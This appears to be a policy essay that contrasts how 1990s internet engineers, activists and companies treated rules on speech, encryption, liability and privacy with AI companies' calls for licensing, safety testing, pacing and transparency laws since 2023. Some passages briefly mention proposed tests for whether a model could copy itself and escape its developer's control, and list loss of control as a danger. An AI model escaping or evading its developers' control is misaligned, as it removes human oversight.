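# Why AI builders ask to be regulated when early internet builders refused

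## Who the builders are and what regulation means here

In the 1990s many of the people who built the internet fought government rules for it, and the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments. Since 2023 the heads and staff of leading artificial intelligence companies have asked governments to regulate them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in a November 2026 essay, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

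The simple contrast between AI builders and early internet builders groups together very different people and rules. The "builders" include university engineers, campaigners and billionaires, and "regulation" can mean anything from a ban on indecent messages to a safety test for an AI system.

### A public network and a private race

The internet builders are the engineers, activists and company founders who made and spoke for the internet from about 1989 to 2000. The internet grew out of research that American taxpayers paid for. The Defense Department financed the first network from 1969, and in the 1980s the National Science Foundation built a larger one, NSFNET, to link universities. The foundation reserved NSFNET for research and education, but it and Congress loosened that restriction in the early 1990s. Private carriers took over the traffic, and in 1995 the foundation retired its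 part of the system. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which gave the software away in 1993. After that, anyone with an ordinary computer and a connection could open a website without asking permission.

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, mainly because training costs so much. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The American frontier companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They answer to investors, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public.

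A government that wants to regulate frontier AI can therefore identify the people it needs to talk to. In September 2026, President Trump gathered the industry's leaders around one White House table (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The people who ran the internet's servers in 1995 were too numerous to meet that way.

### Three groups on each side

The internet's technical researchers and engineers, many of them at universities or on government contracts, wrote the protocols computers use to exchange data. They agreed on these in open volunteer bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Activists did much of the public talking. Barlow founded the best-known activist group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in 1990 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the programmer John Gilmore. Barlow was a former cattle rancher and a lyricist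 for the Grateful Dead, and he wrote no protocols. Company leaders were a third group, and some of them had started as engineers. Marc Andreessen co-wrote the Mosaic web browser at a publicly funded centre in Illinois before he co-founded Netscape to sell a browser.

AI has technical researchers too, but at the frontier most of them work inside the companies. Employees who speak out under their own names, or resign in public, play roughly the role that activists played in the 1990s. AI also has outside campaigners, some of whom want much stricter rules than the companies do, but they are not counted as builders here because they do not develop AI systems. The company leaders include Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

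Comparisons between early internet builders and AI builders are fairer when they match people in similar roles. Protocol engineers can be compared with AI scientists, the Electronic Frontier Foundation with employees who sign open letters, and the executives of Netscape or America Online with Altman and Amodei. Popular versions tend to compare a 1990s engineer or activist with a 2020s chief executive, which can mislead. An engineer who wrote a protocol on a university salary had no product for an agency to license and no competitor for a rule to burden, while a chief executive has both, along with lawyers and a lobbying budget. If the two disagree about government, some of the disagreement may come from their jobs rather than from the technology or the decade, and nobody can work out how much by comparing just those two.

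Even so, employees and their companies can be hard to tell apart. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter against their employers. They wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The Hill reported that they wanted the companies to drop agreements that forbid staff to criticise them over risk.

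The much larger letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had a different origin. It was about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees signed on the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the text. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatures are evidence of what these employees were willing to support publicly, but weaker evidence that they were speaking independently of management.

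Most employees at these companies did not sign the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Trask found 546 signatures from Anthropic, nearly a tenth of its staff. OpenAI had 350, or 3.3% of a workforce almost twice as large, and Google DeepMind had 199, or just under 2%. Overall, about 4% signed, and half of the counted signatures came from Anthropic. The share among researchers may well be higher, since the employee totals presumably include sales and office staff, and Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. These figures don't show that AI employees in general want regulation, though not signing doesn't mean they oppose it.

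Some employees want stricter limits on AI development than their leaders do. In September 2026, the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in development (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it.

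### The kinds of rule

Two kinds of rule dominated the disputes of the 1990s, content bans and limits on encryption. Content bans make it illegal to publish or send certain material. The Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example, made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, until the Supreme Court struck that part down a year later. Limits on encryption restrict the tools people may use to keep messages secret. In the early 1990s, American export law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a programmer who put it where foreigners could download it risked prosecution. Both kinds of rule apply to ordinary users as well as companies, and both affect speech and privacy.

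The AI debate is more about products. Under licensing, a firm needs the government's permission before it can sell a product, such as a new drug. Mandatory testing and audits require a firm to let qualified people examine its product or conduct. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used aviation as his example and proposed that outside experts test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block any model it judged too dangerous. This is close to licensing, except that a firm could go ahead without the government's approval unless the government blocked the model.

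Disclosure duties are milder. They require a company to publish or report information but let it decide whether to release a product. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported, requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. A carmaker whose brakes fail can expect to lose in court. Software makers have had much less to fear, partly because people click through licence agreements that make customers bear the risk. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a paper by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two legal scholars who knew of no court that had treated an engineer's failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. Frank expected the same gap in liability for AI.

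Immunity is the reverse of liability. It protects someone from being sued. Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the same Communications Decency Act, a person defamed by a stranger on a web forum can sue the stranger but generally not the forum. This protection of online services from liability for what their users post is called intermediary immunity. It is also a government rule, and a very valuable one to the companies it covers, which is one reason to be careful about saying that internet builders wanted no rules.

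A national law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same matter. Section 230 preempts state laws that conflict with it, and a federal AI statute could do the same to SB 53. A company that asks for one national standard may therefore be asking for more or less regulation, depending on what the national law contains and which state laws it would override.

### Promises without a law

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that no law enforces. At the White House in September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that it created no legally binding rules. A signatory that breaks its word may be embarrassed,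 but it would not be fined under the accord.

Self-regulation goes further than a single promise, because an industry writes and polices its own rules, often to avoid a law. In the mid-1990s, when Congress was considering the Communications Decency Act, web engineers developed a labelling system called PICS so that parents could filter what their children saw and Congress would have less reason to ban the material. The White House accord was also a form of self-regulation, since Basu's summary of its terms was "police yourselves". Karpf asked whether anyone should let the AI industry do that.

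Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. CSIS cites a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, which many businesses joined but few contributed anything useful to. In aviation, by contrast, airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to a neutral research organisation, which circulates them without names, and safety has improved. Airlines risk less by being candid because their reports don't go directly to competitors or regulators.

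The AI case is also odd because companies face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. Competitors who agree to do so can look like a cartel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and conceded that some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support. So part of what AI companies want from government is permission to restrain themselves together.

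### Four things that "asking" can mean

The least demanding request is a general appeal for government to act. VandeHei and Allen quote Suleyman as saying that "there is no path forward without regulation", which commits Microsoft to no particular rule. An appeal can also leave out the speaker's present products. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted oversight for future systems more powerful than any existing technology, but warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

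A detailed proposal specifies who must do what, and who checks. Amodei's aviation-style plan qualifies, because a critic can examine each clause and ask which companies it would affect. The line between appeal and proposal is not sharp. Amodei called the legislative principles he published in November 2026 an early outline, and on the same day OpenAI presented its ideas in *People must remain in control of the future* as a starting point for shared standards.

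Supporting a particular bill is a stronger act than calling for regulation in general, because the text exists and legislators may pass it. Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation, so backing them shows support for disclosure duties but is little evidence of how Anthropic would act if a bill requiring testing came to a vote.

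Once a law is in force, a company accepts enforcement if it hands over records, pays fines or holds back a product when an official tells it to, and does not then try to gut the law. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed training a new model by six weeks and let outside evaluators work inside the company. Those steps may have been costly, but Anthropic could reverse them. At the national level in the United States, there has been little enforcement for companies to accept. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

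### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why AI builders ask for the regulation that so many internet builders refused, and more than one may be true of the same person. The first is belief in the risk, meaning that AI builders think AI could do enormous harm and that no company can prevent it alone. The second is business strategy, meaning that companies expect rules to win them trust, hold back competitors or head off something worse. The third is field culture, because the internet's engineers and activists learned to distrust government, while AI researchers came up through a field where people had long discussed the dangers of succeeding. The fourth is different circumstances, meaning that either group would have behaved differently if it had faced the other's technology, costs, public and laws.

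## What internet builders refused and what they asked for

All four explanations rest on the premise that internet builders refused regulation, which is true of rules about speech and encryption but much less true of commercial law. Engineers and activists fought hard against the speech and encryption rules and defeated most of them, with companies often joining late. In the same years, internet companies asked the federal government for protection from lawsuits, limits on taxes and action against a dominant competitor, and they got much of what they asked for.

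### The engineers

The engineers began the period on good terms with the government. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of machines. Two months later the Internet Activities Board, the committee of researchers that oversaw the network's design, published a two-page policy called *Ethics and the Internet* (1989). The board called access to the internet "a privilege" and reasoned that, since the government provided so many of the network's resources, abuse was "a Federal matter above and beyond simple professional ethics". It listed five kinds of unethical conduct: breaking into machines, disrupting the network, wasting its resources, destroying data and compromising users' privacy. It also promised to work with federal agencies to make the network harder to disrupt, but worried that security measures could backfire if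 they slowed the free flow of information.

Engineers hostile to government as such would hardly have written this policy. But the Defense Department's research agency is listed as an author alongside the board, which was setting house rules for a network that its sponsors paid for. The policy is therefore good evidence of how researchers treated a funder, but poor evidence of how they would have received a regulator of private internet firms, because almost no such firms existed in 1989.

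The engineers' most famous line about authority comes from David Clark, an MIT researcher who had been a leader of the internet's technical community since 1976. In July 1992, he showed the engineers' standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a slide with the words "We reject: kings, presidents and voting," and offered "rough consensus and running code" instead (Clark, 1992, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*). Rough consensus means a group goes ahead once most participants broadly agree, without counting votes. Running code means somebody has made the proposal work.

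Clark wrote the line in answer to a question just above it on the slide, about how the internet's own community should manage change and growth. People often quote it more broadly, as a rejection of government. At the time, the engineers were quarrelling with their own board. A few weeks earlier, at a meeting in Kobe, Japan, the board had backed a replacement for the internet's addressing system that drew on OSI, a rival family of standards that many governments favoured. In *OSI*, a later mailing-list exchange, the engineer Dave Crocker called this "a spontaneous and preemptive termination of the consensus effort". By his account, only personal respect for the board's members stopped the engineers from disbanding it. On a later slide, Clark compared the existing procedure for approving standards to the House of Lords.

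The narrow reading can go too far, because *rough consensus and running code* became a creed. The article *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* presents it as a statement of the engineers' political values as well as their technical ones. A 1990s magazine text reproduced by Elon University calls it the IETF's anthem and mentions T-shirts bearing the slogan. *Why the Internet is Good*, a 1999 essay on a Harvard website, argues that the internet's own governance had solved most of its problems well, so governments should "tread lightly upon the Net" and might learn something from it. Even that essay asks governments for restraint and doesn't tell them to stay out.

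Clark's talk also shows that the engineers could worry about their own technology. The historian Russell (2014) reports in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* that security troubled Clark more than the strains of commercial growth. Clark asked in his slides whether the 1990s would be "the decade of the cyber-terrorist", and he thought the difficulty was "assigning the correct degree of fear to distant elephants". He proposed to fix insecure services, redesign parts of the network and "lobby for better system security", but he didn't propose a regulator.

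Encryption brought the engineers into open conflict with governments. In August 1996 the two bodies that oversaw their work, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), issued a joint statement, RFC 1984 (IAB and IESG, 1996). It opposed four policies: export controls on encryption, limits on key strength, outright bans, and key escrow, which requires users to give a copy of their secret keys to the government or another third party.

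Their case was almost entirely practical. Export controls could not contain a technique that textbooks described and any hobbyist could program on a PC, so the controls would mainly shift sales to foreign competitors. If one country could break a short key, so could other countries and large criminal enterprises, and faster computers would make short keys even easier to break. Escrow would create a store of secrets for attackers to target. It would not catch serious criminals, who could encrypt a message with their own system first and then hide that by encrypting it again with the escrowed system. A company working in two countries with conflicting rules might have to use weak encryption to satisfy both.

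Commercial concerns appear throughout this argument. Of the two chairs who signed it, Fred Baker worked for the network equipment maker Cisco and Brian Carpenter worked at CERN. The statement also contains a small request to governments. Secure trade needs certification authorities, which vouch that a public key belongs to the person who claims it, and the two bodies thought that many governments "will and should run their own". They kept to their main position, and in December 1998 the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) deplored new limits on encryption software under an international export-control pact, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

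Wiretapping divided the engineers more. A 1994 American law required telephone companies to build in access for police. As telephone calls moved onto the internet, some members of an IETF working group asked whether the new standards should include such access. The message that opened the debate, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, set out reasons to include it. If interception had to exist, perhaps the IETF could make it as secure as possible and ensure a reliable audit trail. Refusing might also hurt the IETF's standing with regulators and let others take over part of its work.

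*Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and governments' policies* (Floyd, 2003) quotes a Wired report that "a grim debate" followed, with thousands of messages over four months. Close to 500 people joined a special mailing list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands there, few people strongly supported interception features and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the room abstained.

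*IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), by the IAB and IESG, rejected designing internet standards to support wiretapping. Laws on interception differ between countries, so the two bodies thought an international standards group was the wrong place to design for them. A wiretap function would also make protocols more complex, and therefore more likely to have security flaws. Since a tap has to work without alerting the sender, a system that contains one can guarantee privacy only while the tap is off. The bodies took no moral position on wiretapping because their members disagreed about it and they saw no way for a protocol to detect whether a particular tap was moral. They asked anyone who built wiretapping features to publish the design so that others could check it.

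In October 2004 Cisco published its own architecture for lawful interception. Baker (2005) told fellow network engineers in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* that he had co-written it. He had chaired the IETF when it declined to do the same work. The IETF's steering group let Cisco's document into the engineers' series with a note pointing readers to the policy of 2000. The IETF had refused to put wiretapping into the common standards but left companies free to obey the law in their own products, which was a much more limited refusal than "government keep out".

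### Activists and users

Activists first rallied in large numbers against the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls that the White House announced in April 1993. The chip used a secret algorithm from the National Security Agency (NSA), and two government bodies would hold the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in. The administration adopted it in February 1994, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which was founded during the campaign.

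Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership organisation in Palo Alto, organised the opposition to Clipper. In January 1994, CPSR (1994) sent President Clinton a letter from more than three dozen experts, including Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, whose work in the 1970s founded modern public-key encryption. They objected that federal agencies had designed Clipper in secret and kept critical parts classified. Several hundred people had opposed the plan when the Commerce Department asked for comments, and fewer than a handful had supported it. The government called Clipper voluntary, but the signatories doubted it would stay that way, because rival standards could not survive against one backed by such a large customer.

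Some signatories had a commercial interest. Jim Bidzos signed from RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and clearly stood to gain from a free market in it. That doesn't make the objections wrong, and most signatories had no such stake, but it was already hard in the 1990s to separate people's principles from their financial interests.

CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) reports more than 47,000 signatures by the end of April, all collected over the internet. They came from over 1,300 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Apple, and nearly a thousand came from government and military sites. People signed as individuals, so the count doesn't show what the companies' management wanted. CPSR also cited a Time/CNN poll in which 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip.

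Clipper had serious defenders. *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)* (Abelson, Fischer and Costello, 2005), a history of the dispute written for an MIT course, quotes the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who warned that without something like Clipper all communications would be "immune from lawful interception". Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, attributed the opposition to "romantic high-tech anarchism". Some of the opposition did fit that description, such as Barlow's claim in Wired that Clipper was an attempt to establish "imperial control over cyberspace".

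The chip failed anyway. Matt Blaze of Bell Labs found a way to defeat its escrow feature, and by July 1994 the administration was shifting towards escrow in software. Government documents that EPIC obtained in 1995 supported the experts' doubts about the word "voluntary". They showed that the FBI had concluded two years earlier that Clipper could succeed only if the law banned the alternatives. Abelson, Fischer and Costello recount that the administration had spent 1994 assuring people that it planned no such ban. This episode deserves some weight in explaining why internet builders distrusted government, because here the distrust was correct. In January 2000 the Commerce Department also loosened most of the export limits on encryption.

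The Communications Decency Act (CDA) produced a larger protest. Senators James Exon, a Democrat, and Slade Gorton, a Republican, introduced the bill in February 1995, and the Senate passed it in June by 84 votes to 16. In February 1996, Congress enacted a version of it as part of a telecommunications law. Anyone who broke its ban on "indecent" material risked a $250,000 fine and two years in prison. In *Exon Communications Decency Act*, an alert from the Washington civil-liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Seiger (1996) asked people to turn their web pages black for 48 hours once President Clinton signed the bill.

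President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996, and more than a thousand web pages went black in protest that day, according to Benton's *Web Users Dress Pages in Black As A Protest of Communications Act* (1996). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helped organise the protest, has cited estimates that more than 5% of all websites took part. Netscape adopted the slogan "Netscape supports open standards, including the First Amendment", and Yahoo joined the blue-ribbon campaign that followed.

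The protesters objected to the word "indecent" in the law, and generally did not argue that law had no place online. They pointed out that sending obscene material was already a crime and that software could let parents screen what their children saw. In The Spokesman-Review's *Hundreds More Internet Sites Go Dark In Protest*, Daniel Weitzner of CDT said that courts had defined obscenity well, but that indecency "could include almost anything that someone finds offensive". Supporters of the law, such as the Family Research Council, thought fears of censorship were exaggerated.

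One text from that day did reject government altogether, and it has influenced how all the others are remembered. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, written while he was attending the World Economic Forum in Davos, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He wrote that many of the problems they wanted to solve did not exist, and that where there were real conflicts and wrongs, "we will identify them and address them by our means". The only law that all of cyberspace's cultures would recognise, he said, was the Golden Rule. He argued that legal concepts such as property and identity did not apply in cyberspace because they rested on matter, which cyberspace lacked.

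Barlow's declaration has obvious flaws as an account of the internet in 1996. He told governments that they could not build cyberspace as if it were "a public construction project", but the American government had done something close to that. He admitted that nobody had elected him, and in the email that introduced the text he joked about its "characteristic grandiosity". He also relied on the institutions he was dismissing. He objected that the new law "repudiates your own Constitution", and on the day he published the declaration, his own organisation joined a federal lawsuit to strike the law down. By 2004 he was saying of his earlier optimism that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

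The lawsuits against the indecency rules worked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) led the first, which EFF joined. The CDT's *Broad Coalition Challenges CDA* (1996) announced another less than three weeks later, with America Online, CompuServe, Prodigy, Microsoft and Apple among the plaintiffs alongside librarians, booksellers and newspaper editors. The coalition argued that the internet deserved at least as much protection as print and that parents, rather than the federal government, should decide what came into their homes. Its members included SurfWatch and Microsystems Software, which sold filtering programs to parents. The ACLU's chronology shows that within weeks the government had agreed not to prosecute anyone under the rules until a three-judge panel ruled.

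In June 1997, in Reno v. ACLU, the Supreme Court struck down the two provisions by nine votes to none, though two justices would have saved part of the law, according to the Media Coalition's summary. In the excerpts in Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that government may regulate broadcasting more heavily than print because frequencies are scarce and programmes enter the home uninvited, and that neither was true of the internet. He also found the law too vague for a criminal statute. Since websites and chat rooms had no workable way of checking ages, he reasoned, obeying it would have meant silencing adults in order to protect children. Barlow's complaint that the Act made it a crime to swear online had some basis, because the government's own expert had acknowledged that using any of seven well-known "dirty words" could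 be a felony.

The judgment was about the content of speech, not taxes, contracts, fraud, competition or the handling of personal data, and the public wanted more law on some of these. The best-known evidence comes from Georgia Tech's Graphics, Visualization and Usability Center (GVU), which surveyed web users about twice a year from 1994 to 1998. In the spring of 1997, nearly 20,000 people answered, and they most often named censorship as the most important issue facing the internet. That autumn, with about 10,000 respondents, privacy moved ahead of censorship, by roughly 30% to 24%. Around seven in ten also agreed that new laws should protect privacy online.

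GVU's respondents volunteered after seeing a link or an announcement, so they were probably more experienced and more engaged than the average user, and the sample was not representative even with ten or twenty thousand people. A large majority of them wanted privacy laws. If early enthusiasts were the people most hostile to government, the survey should have understated the demand for such laws among internet users as a whole.

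### The companies

The companies that sued over the CDA had done little to stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Lobby Emerging to Fight Restrictions on the Internet*, published later that February, reported that while the bill was in Congress, the online services had lobbied to make their users, "not themselves", responsible for violations. A Microsoft spokesman said his company had not fought harder because the ban was part of a telecommunications bill that the industry wanted. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes that larger law as an attempt to open telephone, cable and broadcast markets to competition, which required more than 100 rulemakings and other actions by the Federal Communications Commission. So Microsoft did less to oppose a rule it disliked partly because it hoped to benefit from many others.

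Two court rulings gave the services good reason to think about liability. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe to a bookshop and ruled that it was not responsible for defamation it knew nothing about, because it did not review what appeared on its forums. Prodigy, by contrast, advertised itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words and appointed volunteers to manage its discussion boards. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of these boards that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, was committing fraud. The brokerage sued Prodigy for $200 million, and in May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy had the liability of a publisher because it controlled content.

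The two cases gave the services a perverse incentive, because a service that tried to clean up its forums risked ruinous damages, while one that ignored them was fairly safe. (The anonymous user's accusations had some basis. Regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont from the securities industry in 1996, and its leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud.) The services wanted Congress to undo the Stratton Oakmont ruling. Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, were looking for an alternative to Exon's bill and agreed to sponsor the change. They introduced their bill on 30 June 1995, about five weeks after the judgment, according to Seiger's chronology. The House adopted it on 4 August with only four members against.

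The result was Section 230, which gives online services immunity for users' posts and protects them when they remove material in good faith. Together, these protections overrode the reasoning in the Prodigy case. Congress also wrote in the section that it wanted an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", even though the section was itself a federal law protecting one industry.

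Cox and Wyden had meant their bill to replace the indecency ban, but Congress passed both together. When the Supreme Court struck down the ban, which the companies had opposed, the immunity they had asked for in Cox and Wyden's bill remained. Protecting companies did not necessarily mean protecting speech, and Seiger's chronology contains an early sign of this. In March 1995, Gorton amended the Senate bill to give providers some protection, but Seiger complained that it still infringed on users' privacy and free speech.

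Lawyers who advised the companies remember the 1990s as a time of light regulation. In the Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024), Larry Sonsini, who advised Netscape and Google, called it "a forgiving regulatory environment", and Kenton King, who advised Yahoo, called Section 230 "foundational in many ways". Sonsini added that it had not felt forgiving then, because semiconductors and personal computers had faced little regulation either. Most internet executives of the 1990s had never experienced close regulation.

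The Clinton administration largely agreed with them. Five days after the Supreme Court's decision, it published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy paper whose opening principle was that the private sector should lead. The Framework called for governments to avoid undue restrictions and, where they did need to act, to provide "a predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment for commerce". This still takes a lot of law, because online buyers and sellers need enforceable contracts, a way to sign them, copyright protection and some certainty about tax.

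Over the next three years, Congress granted much of this, with the industry's encouragement. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed the same year, made it illegal to break digital copy protection, which software, film and record companies had wanted. It also limited online services' liability for their users' copyright infringement, at the services' urging. In 2000, a federal law gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. The tax and signature laws also overrode state rules, so the internet industry was seeking federal preemption long before AI companies were.

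Netscape went further in August 1996, six months after its slogan about the First Amendment, when its lawyers urged the Justice Department to act against Microsoft, which was giving away a rival browser with Windows. Jim Barksdale, Netscape's chief executive, made the case to a Senate committee in March 1998, and the department and a group of states sued Microsoft that May. America Online spent 1999 pressing for rules to make cable companies open their fast new lines to competing internet providers. In January 2000 it announced a merger with Time Warner, which owned cable systems, and stopped asking for a government mandate. America Online's business interests explain both positions more easily than any principle about government does.

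Among commercial matters, companies most clearly refused regulation on privacy. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on a survey of some 1,400 websites. Most collected personal information, but only 14% of the commercial sites told visitors anything about what they did with it. The same month about 50 companies and trade groups, including America Online, Microsoft, IBM and Netscape, launched the Online Privacy Alliance. With a law visibly on the way, its members chose to regulate themselves. They promised to post privacy policies, give people some choice over the use of their data and keep the data secure. That October Congress passed a privacy law for children under 13. The industry put up little resistance, but the alliance argued that adults needed no equivalent.

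For a while the FTC accepted self-regulation. Then in May 2000 it reported that only 20% of a random sample of busy websites even partly met all four of its standards: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. Among the most popular sites the figure was 42%. Two years of voluntary effort had produced many more privacy policies, but most sites still fell short of the FTC's standards. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. The industry objected, and Congress did not pass one.

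The table sorts the main disputes by rule. The word "refused" fits the first four rows. In the next five, internet companies asked for laws, and in the last row they resisted a law that most of GVU's respondents wanted.

| Rule | Builders against | Builders in favour | Position by the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on "indecent" material (CDA) | Activists; companies, mostly after it passed | None of note | Struck down in 1997 |
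| Clipper chip and key escrow | Engineers, activists, many company employees | Very few | Clipper abandoned |
| Export limits on encryption | Engineers, activists, software companies | Very few | Mostly loosened |
| Wiretap features in internet standards | Many engineers, with many abstaining | A few engineers | IETF declined |
| Immunity for users' posts (Section 230) | None of note | Online services | Law since 1996 |
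| Freeze on new internet access taxes | None of note | Internet companies | Law since 1998 |
| Legal force for electronic signatures | None of note | Internet companies | Law since 2000 |
| Antitrust action against Microsoft | Microsoft | Netscape | Suit won at trial, on appeal |
| Open access to cable lines | Cable companies | America Online, until its merger | Imposed on America Online and Time Warner as a merger condition |
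| General online privacy law | Online Privacy Alliance | Privacy activists | No law, despite the FTC's request |

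## What AI companies have asked governments to do

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards, including Altman's own company. He also asked for tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Internet companies in the 1990s had also asked Congress for laws, but mostly for laws that protected them or restrained others.

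Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought Congress had failed to act in time on social media, and some of his colleagues brought up Section 230, the immunity that online services won in 1996. Altman answered that Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI, and he did not ask for a similar immunity.

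Durbin's remark applies more to Altman than to the industry as a whole. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company witness, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she saw no need for a new agency. Altman was clear about the penalty he wanted, but he did not specify the level of capability at which a developer would need a licence, so it was unclear who would face that penalty.

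### Inspectors, a statement and some promises

Six days later, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever extended the idea to other countries in a post titled "Governance of superintelligence". According to The Decoder, they wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful future systems, require audits of them and restrict their use. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either in a joint project that major governments would launch or through an agreement to limit how fast capabilities grew. Such an agreement is close to what AI leaders began to call pacing three years later.

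The atomic agency is a limited model for enforcement. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to let them in, but when a country cheats, the agency's main option is to report it to the UN Security Council. The post exempted weaker systems, so the Senate request could have affected OpenAI's business much sooner.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, along with several hundred researchers and public figures. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed completely about remedies could sign it. It declared what the signatories feared but hardly counts as a request to government.

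That July, Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and compared the models to cars and aeroplanes. A few days earlier, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models and share information about risks. Congress passed neither Altman's licensing scheme nor Amodei's tests, which left only the voluntary commitments at the federal level.

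### Smaller requests in 2024 and 2025

AI companies became less enthusiastic about regulation over the next two years. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. That position is hard to reconcile with the licence he proposed in 2023.

Amodei kept asking for a law, but a much milder one. He opposed a Senate draft that would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years, and asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies and gave outside researchers early access, though no federal statute required this. Such a law would therefore have required little new of those three companies, but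 it would have stopped them from quietly abandoning these practices and bound competitors that had never adopted them.

Amodei later gave two reasons for asking for so little. The exact form of the dangers was still unclear in 2023 and 2024, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Most policymakers also saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and transparency felt like "all that was possible". The second reason probably mattered more, since he had asked for mandatory tests in July 2023, when the dangers were even less clear, though he also told the senators then that the science of testing was immature.

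### The June proposals

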